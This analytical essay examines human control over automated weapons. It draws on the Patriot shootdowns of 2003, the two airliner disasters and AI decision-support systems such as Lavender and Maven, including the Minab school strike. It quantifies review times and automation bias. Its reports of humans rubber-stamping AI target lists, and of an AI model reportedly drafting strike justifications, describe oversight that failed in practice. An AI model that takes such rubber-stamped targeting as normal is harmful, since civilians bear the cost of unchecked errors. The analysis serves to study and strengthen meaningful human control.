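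Suppose radar detects a missile 15 kilometres from a ship, and the ship has to destroy it at least 3 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile reaches that line after 40 seconds. If the defending missile takes 5 seconds to get there and the equipment needs 6 seconds between detection and launch, the crew has 29 seconds to decide:

12,000 m ÷ 300 m/s − 5 s − 6 s = 29 s.

If the incoming missile flies three times as fast, the same subtraction leaves just over 2 seconds, less than the 6 seconds the operator in the earlier recall example needed to notice a change and act on it. Four of the slower missiles arriving together would leave about 7 seconds for each. The 6 seconds for the equipment are realistic, since Bode and Watts found similar response times reported for several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir.

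The main danger in air defence is that the crew will mistake something else for a missile. They have less reason than a bomb crew to worry that a correct identification will become outdated, because a missile remains a missile throughout its flight.

### Approval and veto

The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes five levels of human control in *Staying in the Loop* (2016), and Bode and Watts adopt his classification. The first four, which range from deliberation about each target down to a time-limited veto, match the arrangements described earlier. At the fifth level, the program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement.

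When an operator hesitates, looks away or loses the link, a system that needs approval holds its fire, while one that needs only the absence of a veto shoots. Under approval, the operator's doubt therefore protects the object on the screen but may put the people behind the battery at risk. Under a veto, the risk falls on anyone aboard the object.

The same weapon can often either fire automatically or wait for a person to authorise it. In automatic mode, Phalanx can fire by itself within limits people have set. Yet Lord Astor told the British parliament in 2014 that in UK operations a human had to authorise the release of weapons, even with Phalanx. Designers of India's ballistic missile defence have described a system so automated that it may need a person only to abort an interception.

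Bode and Watts argue that approval can turn into a veto in practice when a system works at machine speed. They are right about the deliberation, since an operator with three seconds will probably accept whatever the computer recommends. But approval still differs from a veto if the operator freezes, because a battery that needs approval holds its fire. Since 1987, American law has allowed a ballistic missile defence to use lethal fire only after an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", a phrase nobody has defined. In *Patriot Wars*, which Bode and Watts quote, Hawley (2017) considers little more than "a warm body" at the controls enough to meet the requirement in practice. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

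### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq began, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. American forces have used the Patriot, a long-range system, against aircraft and missiles since the 1980s. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF's inquiry, reconstructs what happened.

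The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. At about 2.48 local time the Tornado, the second of a pair, was starting its descent to the Ali Al Salem air base. Its flight path now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. A symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. They had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

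The RAF board considered the criteria much too broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, rather than the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria can catch a missile that flies a little more slowly than expected or comes from an odd angle, but this battery could hit friendly jets making routine descents to a coalition air base.

An IFF reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form, would have prevented the engagement. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the board concluded that the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had successfully tested the aircraft's equipment before engine start, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any interrogation during the mission. All coalition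 aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too.

The crew also knew little about the airspace beyond what its own radar showed. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the board, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if it had had a wider view. The board calls this isolation "autonomous" operation. The crew launched the missile, but a reader could easily take FlightGlobal's (2004) report that the system was "operating in autonomous mode" to mean that the computer fired by itself.

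### One minute or ten seconds

The board found that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an ARI policy article that argues for a minimum review time, Jacqueline Viteznik writes that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but she gives no source.

The board's figure of one minute is far better supported than Viteznik's shorter one. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from British and American personnel. The shorter figure is also hard to reconcile with the distances. The Tornado was about 5.5 kilometres up, so a missile averaging a kilometre a second would have needed at least five and a half seconds to reach it. That would leave under five seconds for the radar to detect the aircraft, the battery to send the IFF signal and the crew to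 decide. Bode and Watts repeat the board's figure for this incident, but also write that Patriot operators in general have only a few seconds to veto an engagement. Viteznik's figure may come from a general statement like that.

If the crew had only ten seconds, haste could explain the whole accident. If they had a minute, they had time to doubt the symbol on the screen but few ways to check it. Calling headquarters through the neighbouring battery might have taken more than a minute. The simplest check was to wait, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Delay after launch usually makes a target's identification less reliable, but waiting before launch would have made it more reliable in this case.

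Waiting was risky for the crew, since a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming. Their training also discouraged waiting. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision, according to a book by Paul Scharre that Bode and Watts quote. They add that the Army already knew the Patriot's classification was not completely reliable. It treated this as a software problem that engineers would soon fix, and did not tell the operators.

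The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF signal with a control authority after take-off, which would move part of the checking much earlier. Such a test could have revealed the Tornado's fault while its crew still had time to use the procedures for flying without IFF.

### The F/A-18 and 41,000 friendly flights

On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. The system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The public summary of the board's report does not state how long the crew had to decide or which mode the battery was in.

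Bode and Watts write that American forces used the Patriot in automatic mode in both wars against Iraq. Accounts of this mode differ on whether a person must approve a launch or can only veto it. In one description that Bode and Watts quote, a person makes the final launch decision. In another, which they take from Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the system can open fire without further human action once an operator has set it to "ready". An operator who meant only to prepare for a launch would then already have permitted it. The RAF inquiry's account of the Tornado fits only the first description.

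In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar targeted an American aircraft, and the pilot fired on the battery, believing it was an enemy one. The Defense Science Board found the same weaknesses behind the incidents in general. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", which was no surprise because it had also done so in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

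When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy. There were about 4,500 sorties for every enemy missile that Patriots engaged. If IFF fails on one friendly flight in twenty and missiles never reply, there will still be some 230 friendly flights for each missile among the objects that do not reply. A flight path that matches the missile profile reverses these odds only if a missile is more than 230 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to fly that way. Criteria that an aircraft can meet by descending to land are unlikely to be that selective. A single crew watches only part of the sky, so its odds will differ from the average, but it would still need to know roughly how many friendly aircraft are nearby.

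Because of the same imbalance, the Patriot's error rate looks very different depending on how it is measured. Patriots shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they made only eleven engagements in the war, so these two were 18 per cent of the total, a rate that the US Army called unacceptable.

The board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. SpaceNews reported this as a finding that Patriots had been "given too much autonomy". That fairly summarises the third remedy, but giving an isolated operator more control would have achieved little without the other two.

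### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis air defence system, which no cruiser had used in combat before. Bode and Watts, drawing on the Pentagon's investigation, write that the airliner appeared on the radar at 10.47 and that the ship's captain decided to fire at 10.51. During those four minutes the *Vincennes* was also fighting Iranian gunboats. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and repeatedly warned it by radio. They took its silence as a sign of hostile intent, although its pilot was probably not listening on those channels.

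The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, but the display showed it climbing. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The investigators concluded that it had worked as designed, but automation may have contributed to the mistake. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, which the captain did not know, and the old number had passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number could have seen a descending aircraft.

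A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, which did not have Aegis, received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter, and its specialists identified the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired. So four minutes were enough to judge the aircraft correctly, at least on a ship that was not in a gunfight.

The operator who shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 had much less time, about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. On 8 January 2020 his Iranian Tor-M1 battery fired two missiles at the airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. According to General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards, the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles and mistook the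 airliner for one. The operator tried to get authorisation from his superiors but could not reach them because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and he fired.

That explanation needs some caution because it comes from the force that shot the aircraft down. Bode and Watts find it consistent with manual operation, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the Tor's software would hardly have confused the two. If so, the mistake was a human one, caused by haste and expectation. The request to superiors also shows how an approval rule can fail. Under such a rule, the operator should not have launched without an answer, but instead treated the broken link as a reason to decide alone.

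| Shootdown | Time to decide | Mistaken identification | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 4 minutes | Crew took it for a descending F-14 | Reading the altitude on the display |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Software classified it as an anti-radiation missile | IFF reply, view of the wider airspace |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not in the public summary | Software classified it as a ballistic missile | The board cites IFF and shared information for the incidents in general |
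| Flight 752, 2020 | About 10 seconds | Crew took it for a cruise missile, by the Iranian account | Link to superiors |

Crews misidentified both airliners themselves, so automation was not necessary for these disasters. Extreme haste was not necessary either, since the Tornado's attackers had a minute and the crew of the *Vincennes* had four. The crews that shot down the Tornado and Flight 752 were both isolated, unable to see the wider airspace or easily ask anyone about it. Isolation probably also contributed to the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher seems to have operated without its usual command vehicle and large radar. These few cases are all disasters, and nobody has a comparable list of occasions when an operator prevented one by doubting the screen.

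### Twenty-eight air defence systems

To find out whether such incidents reflect a wider pattern, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have used. Eleven are short-range systems, eleven defend a larger area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each system, they described which functions are automated and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could find the figures, they also recorded two rough indicators of human control: the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can track and engage at once. They then studied the airliner and Patriot incidents in detail.

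They conclude that successive upgrades have turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, whose role is minimal but also "impossibly complex". Operators have little to do for most of a shift, but in an emergency they have to judge a decision process they no longer practise and may not understand. The Russian S-400, for example, reportedly responds within 9 to 10 seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. An operator who spent 6 seconds on each target would need more than three and a half minutes to consider them all.

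Bode and Watts argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and can scrutinise its choices and abort an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they met none of the other conditions. Bode and Watts also argue that states, by using such systems for decades, have come to accept a very small human role as normal without openly discussing it, and that this could weaken any future treaty on autonomous weapons.

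The catalogue has clear limits, most of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. It relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and the rules under which crews operate are usually secret. A system may have an automatic mode that its owner seldom uses. The response time measures how fast the equipment is, which can differ greatly from how long a person has to decide. If an object is a minute away, a system that can fire in six seconds leaves its crew most of that minute. The catalogue is therefore better evidence that automation is widespread than that human control has become meaningless. The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from the incidents, which Bode and Watts chose because something had gone wrong.

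Better sensors can give an operator more information in the same few seconds. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, claims that its infrared camera lets an operator distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, where radar shows only that something is there. The crew can use such an image to check a target without calling anybody.

### Sharkey's objection to a short veto

Sharkey considers it unacceptable to give operators only a brief time to veto an attack. This leaves no room for doubt or deliberation, and it strengthens people's tendency to accept what a computer proposes. It also makes attack the default, whereas international humanitarian law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Even superb training would not remove this last problem, because the system would still fire if operators were in doubt and did not veto the attack.

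The argument against a slower defence is that it would fail to protect people. In the example of the fast missile, a ship that waits for careful approval gets hit. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS *Stark* decided not to fire at an Iraqi jet that his crew had watched for an hour, and two missiles from the jet killed 37 sailors. American commanders in the Gulf then received looser rules of engagement, and the *Vincennes* fired under those rules a year later. In 2003 the nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces. After the two shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from an Air Force authority to engage. Hawley writes that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to get authorisation.

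Many critics of autonomous weapons accept part of this reply. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain within meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. Viteznik would also exempt defences against incoming munitions from her minimum review time.

The Patriot shootdowns expose a weakness in this exemption. In Iraq the Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. It was meant to attack only munitions, by stopping ballistic missiles and defending itself against anti-radiation missiles, yet it killed three airmen. A rule that permits a veto for munitions depends on a computer recognising them correctly, and in these shootdowns the computer mistook aircraft for missiles.

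Giving operators little time to veto an attack is therefore easiest to defend when other measures keep people out of the target profile. Commanders can close the airspace around a ship or give returning aircraft a corridor outside the battery's reach. They can also narrow the profile to the missiles the enemy has, and switch to automatic mode only while an attack is under way. The longer that mode stays on, the more likely a friendly aircraft is to fly into the area. These measures would not eliminate mistakes, but they take effect before the last few seconds, when an operator can do least. Where they are missing and the object might have a crew, Sharkey's objection is stronger than the reply. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and was protecting itself, so the argument from fast ballistic missiles does not justify its decision.

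### Harm before correction

Even a good supervisor needs time to stop a system that is making mistakes. Scharre argues that this is where autonomous weapons differ most from weapons that need a person for each engagement. As Gizmodo summarises his argument, an autonomous weapon can do more damage before a human is able to intervene. Roughly, the number of wrong engagements is the firing rate multiplied by the time it takes to intervene. If a system engages one target every 10 seconds and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to halt it, it will make about three wrong engagements:

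30 s ÷ 10 s = 3.

The 30 seconds have to include noticing the mistake, which can take much longer than pressing the button. If noticing takes two minutes, the total rises to about fifteen. Ammunition also sets a limit, since a launcher with four missiles can fire at no more than four targets before somebody reloads it. A designer who cannot make the supervisor faster can still reduce the possible harm by lowering the firing rate or requiring new permission after a fixed number of shots.

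When an operator must approve each launch, they can stop the harm once they become suspicious by not approving the next one. This advantage disappears if the operator approves everything. An operator who accepts one recommendation every 10 seconds and takes 30 seconds to become suspicious will also cause about three wrong engagements.

The calculation covers a single battery, but the coalition had about sixty Patriot units in the field. If the fault is in software or procedures the units share, the others can repeat the mistake after one is halted. The time needed to intervene is then the time it takes to understand the fault and warn every crew. The coalition did not prevent a second shootdown ten days after the Tornado was shot down. A warning only about anti-radiation missiles might not have saved White, because the system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

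## Approving targets that software proposes: how many seconds a review needs

A Patriot crew is short of time because a missile may be on its way, but analysts who approve targets from a list can run short because software proposes targets faster than they can check them. This software, called a decision-support system, proposes or ranks targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. Nothing happens until somebody approves, but approval takes one click, and an analyst can give it without knowing why the software picked the target. Requiring approval may therefore give people no firmer control than a veto over an automatic weapon would.

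### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army had previously allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024).

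The figure of 20 seconds comes from a single officer. In the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the officer said human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and recalled normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Abraham also reported that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. A later +972 Magazine article attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers", which makes one witness sound like several. The officer was describing their own routine, but one unnamed officer's account cannot establish how a whole army worked.

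The same reporting put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, based on a sample. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, some 3,700 of the men had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. Checking that a target is male would catch hardly any of these errors. Five analysts working eight hours a day could review the whole list in just over five days at 20 seconds a name, or in about two and a half years at an hour a name. To finish within four weeks at an hour a name, an army would need more than 160 analysts.

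The IDF rejected this account in a response to the *Guardian*, which had also received the officers' testimony. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. It did not say how long an examination takes. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the two accounts, points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

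The dispute is therefore partly about what analysts did in practice. A directive shows what the army told them to do, and the officer claimed to have done something else. If the army kept records of which files each analyst opened and for how long, publishing them could settle that part of the dispute.

Even a careful review of a name does not establish who will be near the target when the strike happens. According to the magazine's sources, a companion system called Where's Daddy? tracked marked men until they came home, and the air force then bombed the house. Whoever judged the civilian harm needed a fresh look at the building, however long the review of the name had taken.

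### Maven in the war against Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one interface, marks possible targets and recommends weapons for them. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system also used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. The same system therefore produced both the recommendation and the justification that a reviewer might read.

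Officials have been open about the number of targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). That is about 340 a day, in line with the Center for Strategic and International Studies' estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks (cited in Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026).

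The software can propose many more. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports a rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour, citing Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used large language models and 5,000 afterwards. The two sources probably counted different things, since 1,000 an hour would be 24,000 a day.

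Neither Stanley nor Whitworth said how long a person spends on each target, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance in the war. The number of strikes cannot answer the question, because it also matters how many people share the work. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly needed only about 20 people with Maven to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts had reviewed all 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran, each target would have had about 14 minutes of one person's time:

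20 × 12 × 60 min ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 min.

One person working alone would have had 43 seconds per target.

Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* broadcast a bolder comparison by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, whereas in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, planning in 2003 took between 50 and 100 hours of work per target. In the Iran war it took about five minutes per target, even if that person worked 12 hours every day. Sankar presented this speed as an achievement, and he had reason to exaggerate it because his company sells the software.

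Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, then came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its building had been part of the compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

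An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, and the images they used were seven years old. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

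The sources disagree about how much the software contributed. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the site had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but their information was outdated and gave them little reason to doubt it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a later Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's inquiry, in which officials listed old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. These accounts can all be true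 if people let the record go out of date and Maven then passed it on to staff who were working too fast to question it.

At Minab, the final approval mattered less than how long ago someone had last looked at the site accurately. The facts there changed slowly, and the military had about ten years to notice. Another 20 seconds with the same database entry would have changed nothing. A few minutes might have been enough if the reviewer had compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet for the school's website.

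US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That could help, because software can search thousands of images for new walls and playgrounds, but the more it flags, the more hours people need to review the results.

Faster detection can also create decisions that nobody had prepared for. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who told American radio that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also found no evidence that early use of the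 software in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but the number of strikes it supported remains classified, so any such comparison is uncertain.

### Inherent and induced shortages of time

Most of the debate about meaningful human control concerns weapons that select their own targets. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that the standard must also cover decision-support systems, which they call extended meaningful human control. One reason to involve a person is to catch the machine's failures. If that person lacks the time or information to notice a failure, their approval provides only a façade of control. The extended standard requires decision-makers to be able to assess whether the system's inferences are true, judge its recommendations carefully, estimate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter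 out bad advice.

The chapter distinguishes two origins of time pressure. Scarcity of time is inherent when the situation imposes it, as in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. It is induced when superiors expect people to keep pace with the software. The chapter's example of induced scarcity comes from reports on Gaza, where automation allegedly raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source complained that analysts were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This complaint comes from a 2023 article by Abraham, and the 20-second figure comes from his 2024 article on Lavender. The pressure to generate targets may well explain the short reviews, but no witness in the chapter directly connects the two.

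The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Commanders cannot slow down an incoming missile, so they have to prepare before it arrives. They can remove induced scarcity by approving fewer targets or assigning more reviewers. They can tell which kind they face by asking what they would lose by waiting an hour. They may lose a ship that is under missile attack, but they usually lose very little if the target is a building that has stood in Minab for years. Some cases fall in between, such as a militant who stays at a house for one night, or the opening of a war, when an attacker wants to hit many targets before the enemy can disperse. But surprise only requires the strikes to come close together, so staff can check fixed targets during the preceding weeks.

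In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein attributes this pressure to leaders confusing speed and scale with military victory.

Faster software could relieve inherent scarcity, unless verifying its alarms uses up the time it saves. Suppose it recognises a nuclear launch in one minute where human analysts need five. Amoroso and colleagues suspect that leaders could need all four minutes gained, or more, to make sure that the alarm is genuine. A high average accuracy does not show whether today's alarm is the rare false one, AI can make errors that no person would make, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. However, leaders would also have to verify an alarm from human analysts, and other staff could start checking the software's alarm as soon as it is raised. The gain disappears only if the software's alarms take at least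 four minutes longer to verify than the analysts' alarms.

The chapter's legal argument rests on Lavender's reported error rate. Amoroso and colleagues argue that if an army knows 10 per cent of its targets are wrong, it accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it may not lawfully attack. This is right for a campaign, because if errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of at least one wrong target among 100 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997 per cent. But the chance of error in any single strike is still one in ten, and commanders have to judge the lawfulness of each attack. For a single attack, the stronger legal argument is the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The IDF would answer that nobody attacked people merely because they were in the database, so the case again depends on how carefully analysts examined each name.

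### What experiments have measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when warning signs or other available information contradict it. Amoroso and colleagues offer several explanations. A recommendation on the screen is easy to see, while the reasons against it take effort to find, and a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. Analysts also have a career reason to follow the software, because they will be blamed if they override it wrongly but can blame the machine if they follow it. These explanations are plausible, but the chapter adds no experiment of its own.

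Some of the earliest relevant experiments concerned Tomahawk missiles that an operator could redirect in flight. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 Navy personnel on a simulation in which one person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and reassigned them to urgent new targets. They published the results in 2007 as *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse and were less aware of the situation. Performance fell once people were busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. Cummings and Guerlain did not set a time limit for each decision, but supervising more missiles leaves less time for each. The simulation is nearly two decades old, so its exact numbers are a poor guide to current software.

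*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with more than 500 participants in all, that tested how people respond to random advice. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, each for less than a second. They then classified one of the images without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in well over half of the cases. Their accuracy fell from around 70 per cent to around 50. The participants were not soldiers and had only a brief memory to rely on, so it was reasonable for them to be unsure. An analyst who has a file and time to consult it has better grounds for resisting bad advice.

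The largest of these studies is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and they were told different things about how well the adviser had been tested. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make reviewers trust the software more without making them better at spotting errors.

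Neither Holbrook nor Horowitz and Kahn varied how long people had to decide, so their results cannot establish how many seconds a review needs. In a study of automated driving, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the cars. Judgements of position stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20. So people need different amounts of time even for two questions about the same scene, and judging whether a man belongs to an armed group is much harder than judging where a car is.

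### How much the reviewer adds

Even without a stopwatch, it is possible to estimate how far a reviewer changes the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, do this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. Let *Y* be the software's classification of a person or object and *Z* the final decision to strike or not. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the decision, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is what remains of it for somebody who already knows the software's advice. The human share is the ratio of the two:

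Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*).

It is 0 if the advice settles the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose software examines 100 people and marks 50 as targets. An analyst looks only at those 50 and rejects five, so 45 of the 100 become targets. Before the software's advice is known, each person has a 45 per cent chance of becoming a target, which gives an entropy, or uncertainty, of 0.993 bits. Once the advice is known, the decision is certain for the unmarked half, while the 10 per cent chance of rejection leaves 0.469 bits for the marked half. The average over both halves is 0.235 bits, so the analyst's share of the decision is 0.235 ÷ 0.993, or about 24 per cent.

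| Analyst rejects | Human share of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 7% |
| 5 of 50 | 24% |
| 25 of 50 | 62% |

The formula measures the analyst's influence, not the quality of the review. An analyst who rejects five names by drawing lots gets the same 24 per cent as one who finds five real mistakes. If the software were right about everybody, a perfect analyst would reject nobody and score zero. A low share is therefore a reason to ask whether the reviewer could have caught an error, but it is not enough to settle that question.

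Douer and Meyer then calculate what an ideal operator would do in a simplified weapon system. The result depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine each tell targets from non-targets. If the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is between 40 and 80 per cent. An operator who judges the consequences of a mistake very differently from the machine's designers will follow its advice less, which can raise the operator's share from under 10 per cent to 40 or 50 per cent. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

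These figures assume an operator who is fully rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has information that the machine lacks. Few reviewers will meet all three conditions. The model also ignores time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, so it can give the same result for approval and veto, although in practice they differ greatly when an operator hesitates. Time can still affect the result indirectly, because an analyst with 20 seconds will probably distinguish targets less well than one with an hour, which gives the software more influence. But if everything the analyst sees comes from the software, even an hour may help very little.

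### The five-second proposal

Jacqueline Viteznik, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy organisation, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as ships and vehicles, when time is not critical. It would exempt defences against incoming munitions and let commanders waive the delay for operational reasons. Armed forces could also lengthen the delay, for instance where many civilians live.

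Her evidence for the lower limit comes from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, they cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. By this evidence, a reviewer given five seconds would have to decide while still working out what is going on. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, some judgements were still improving after 20 seconds.

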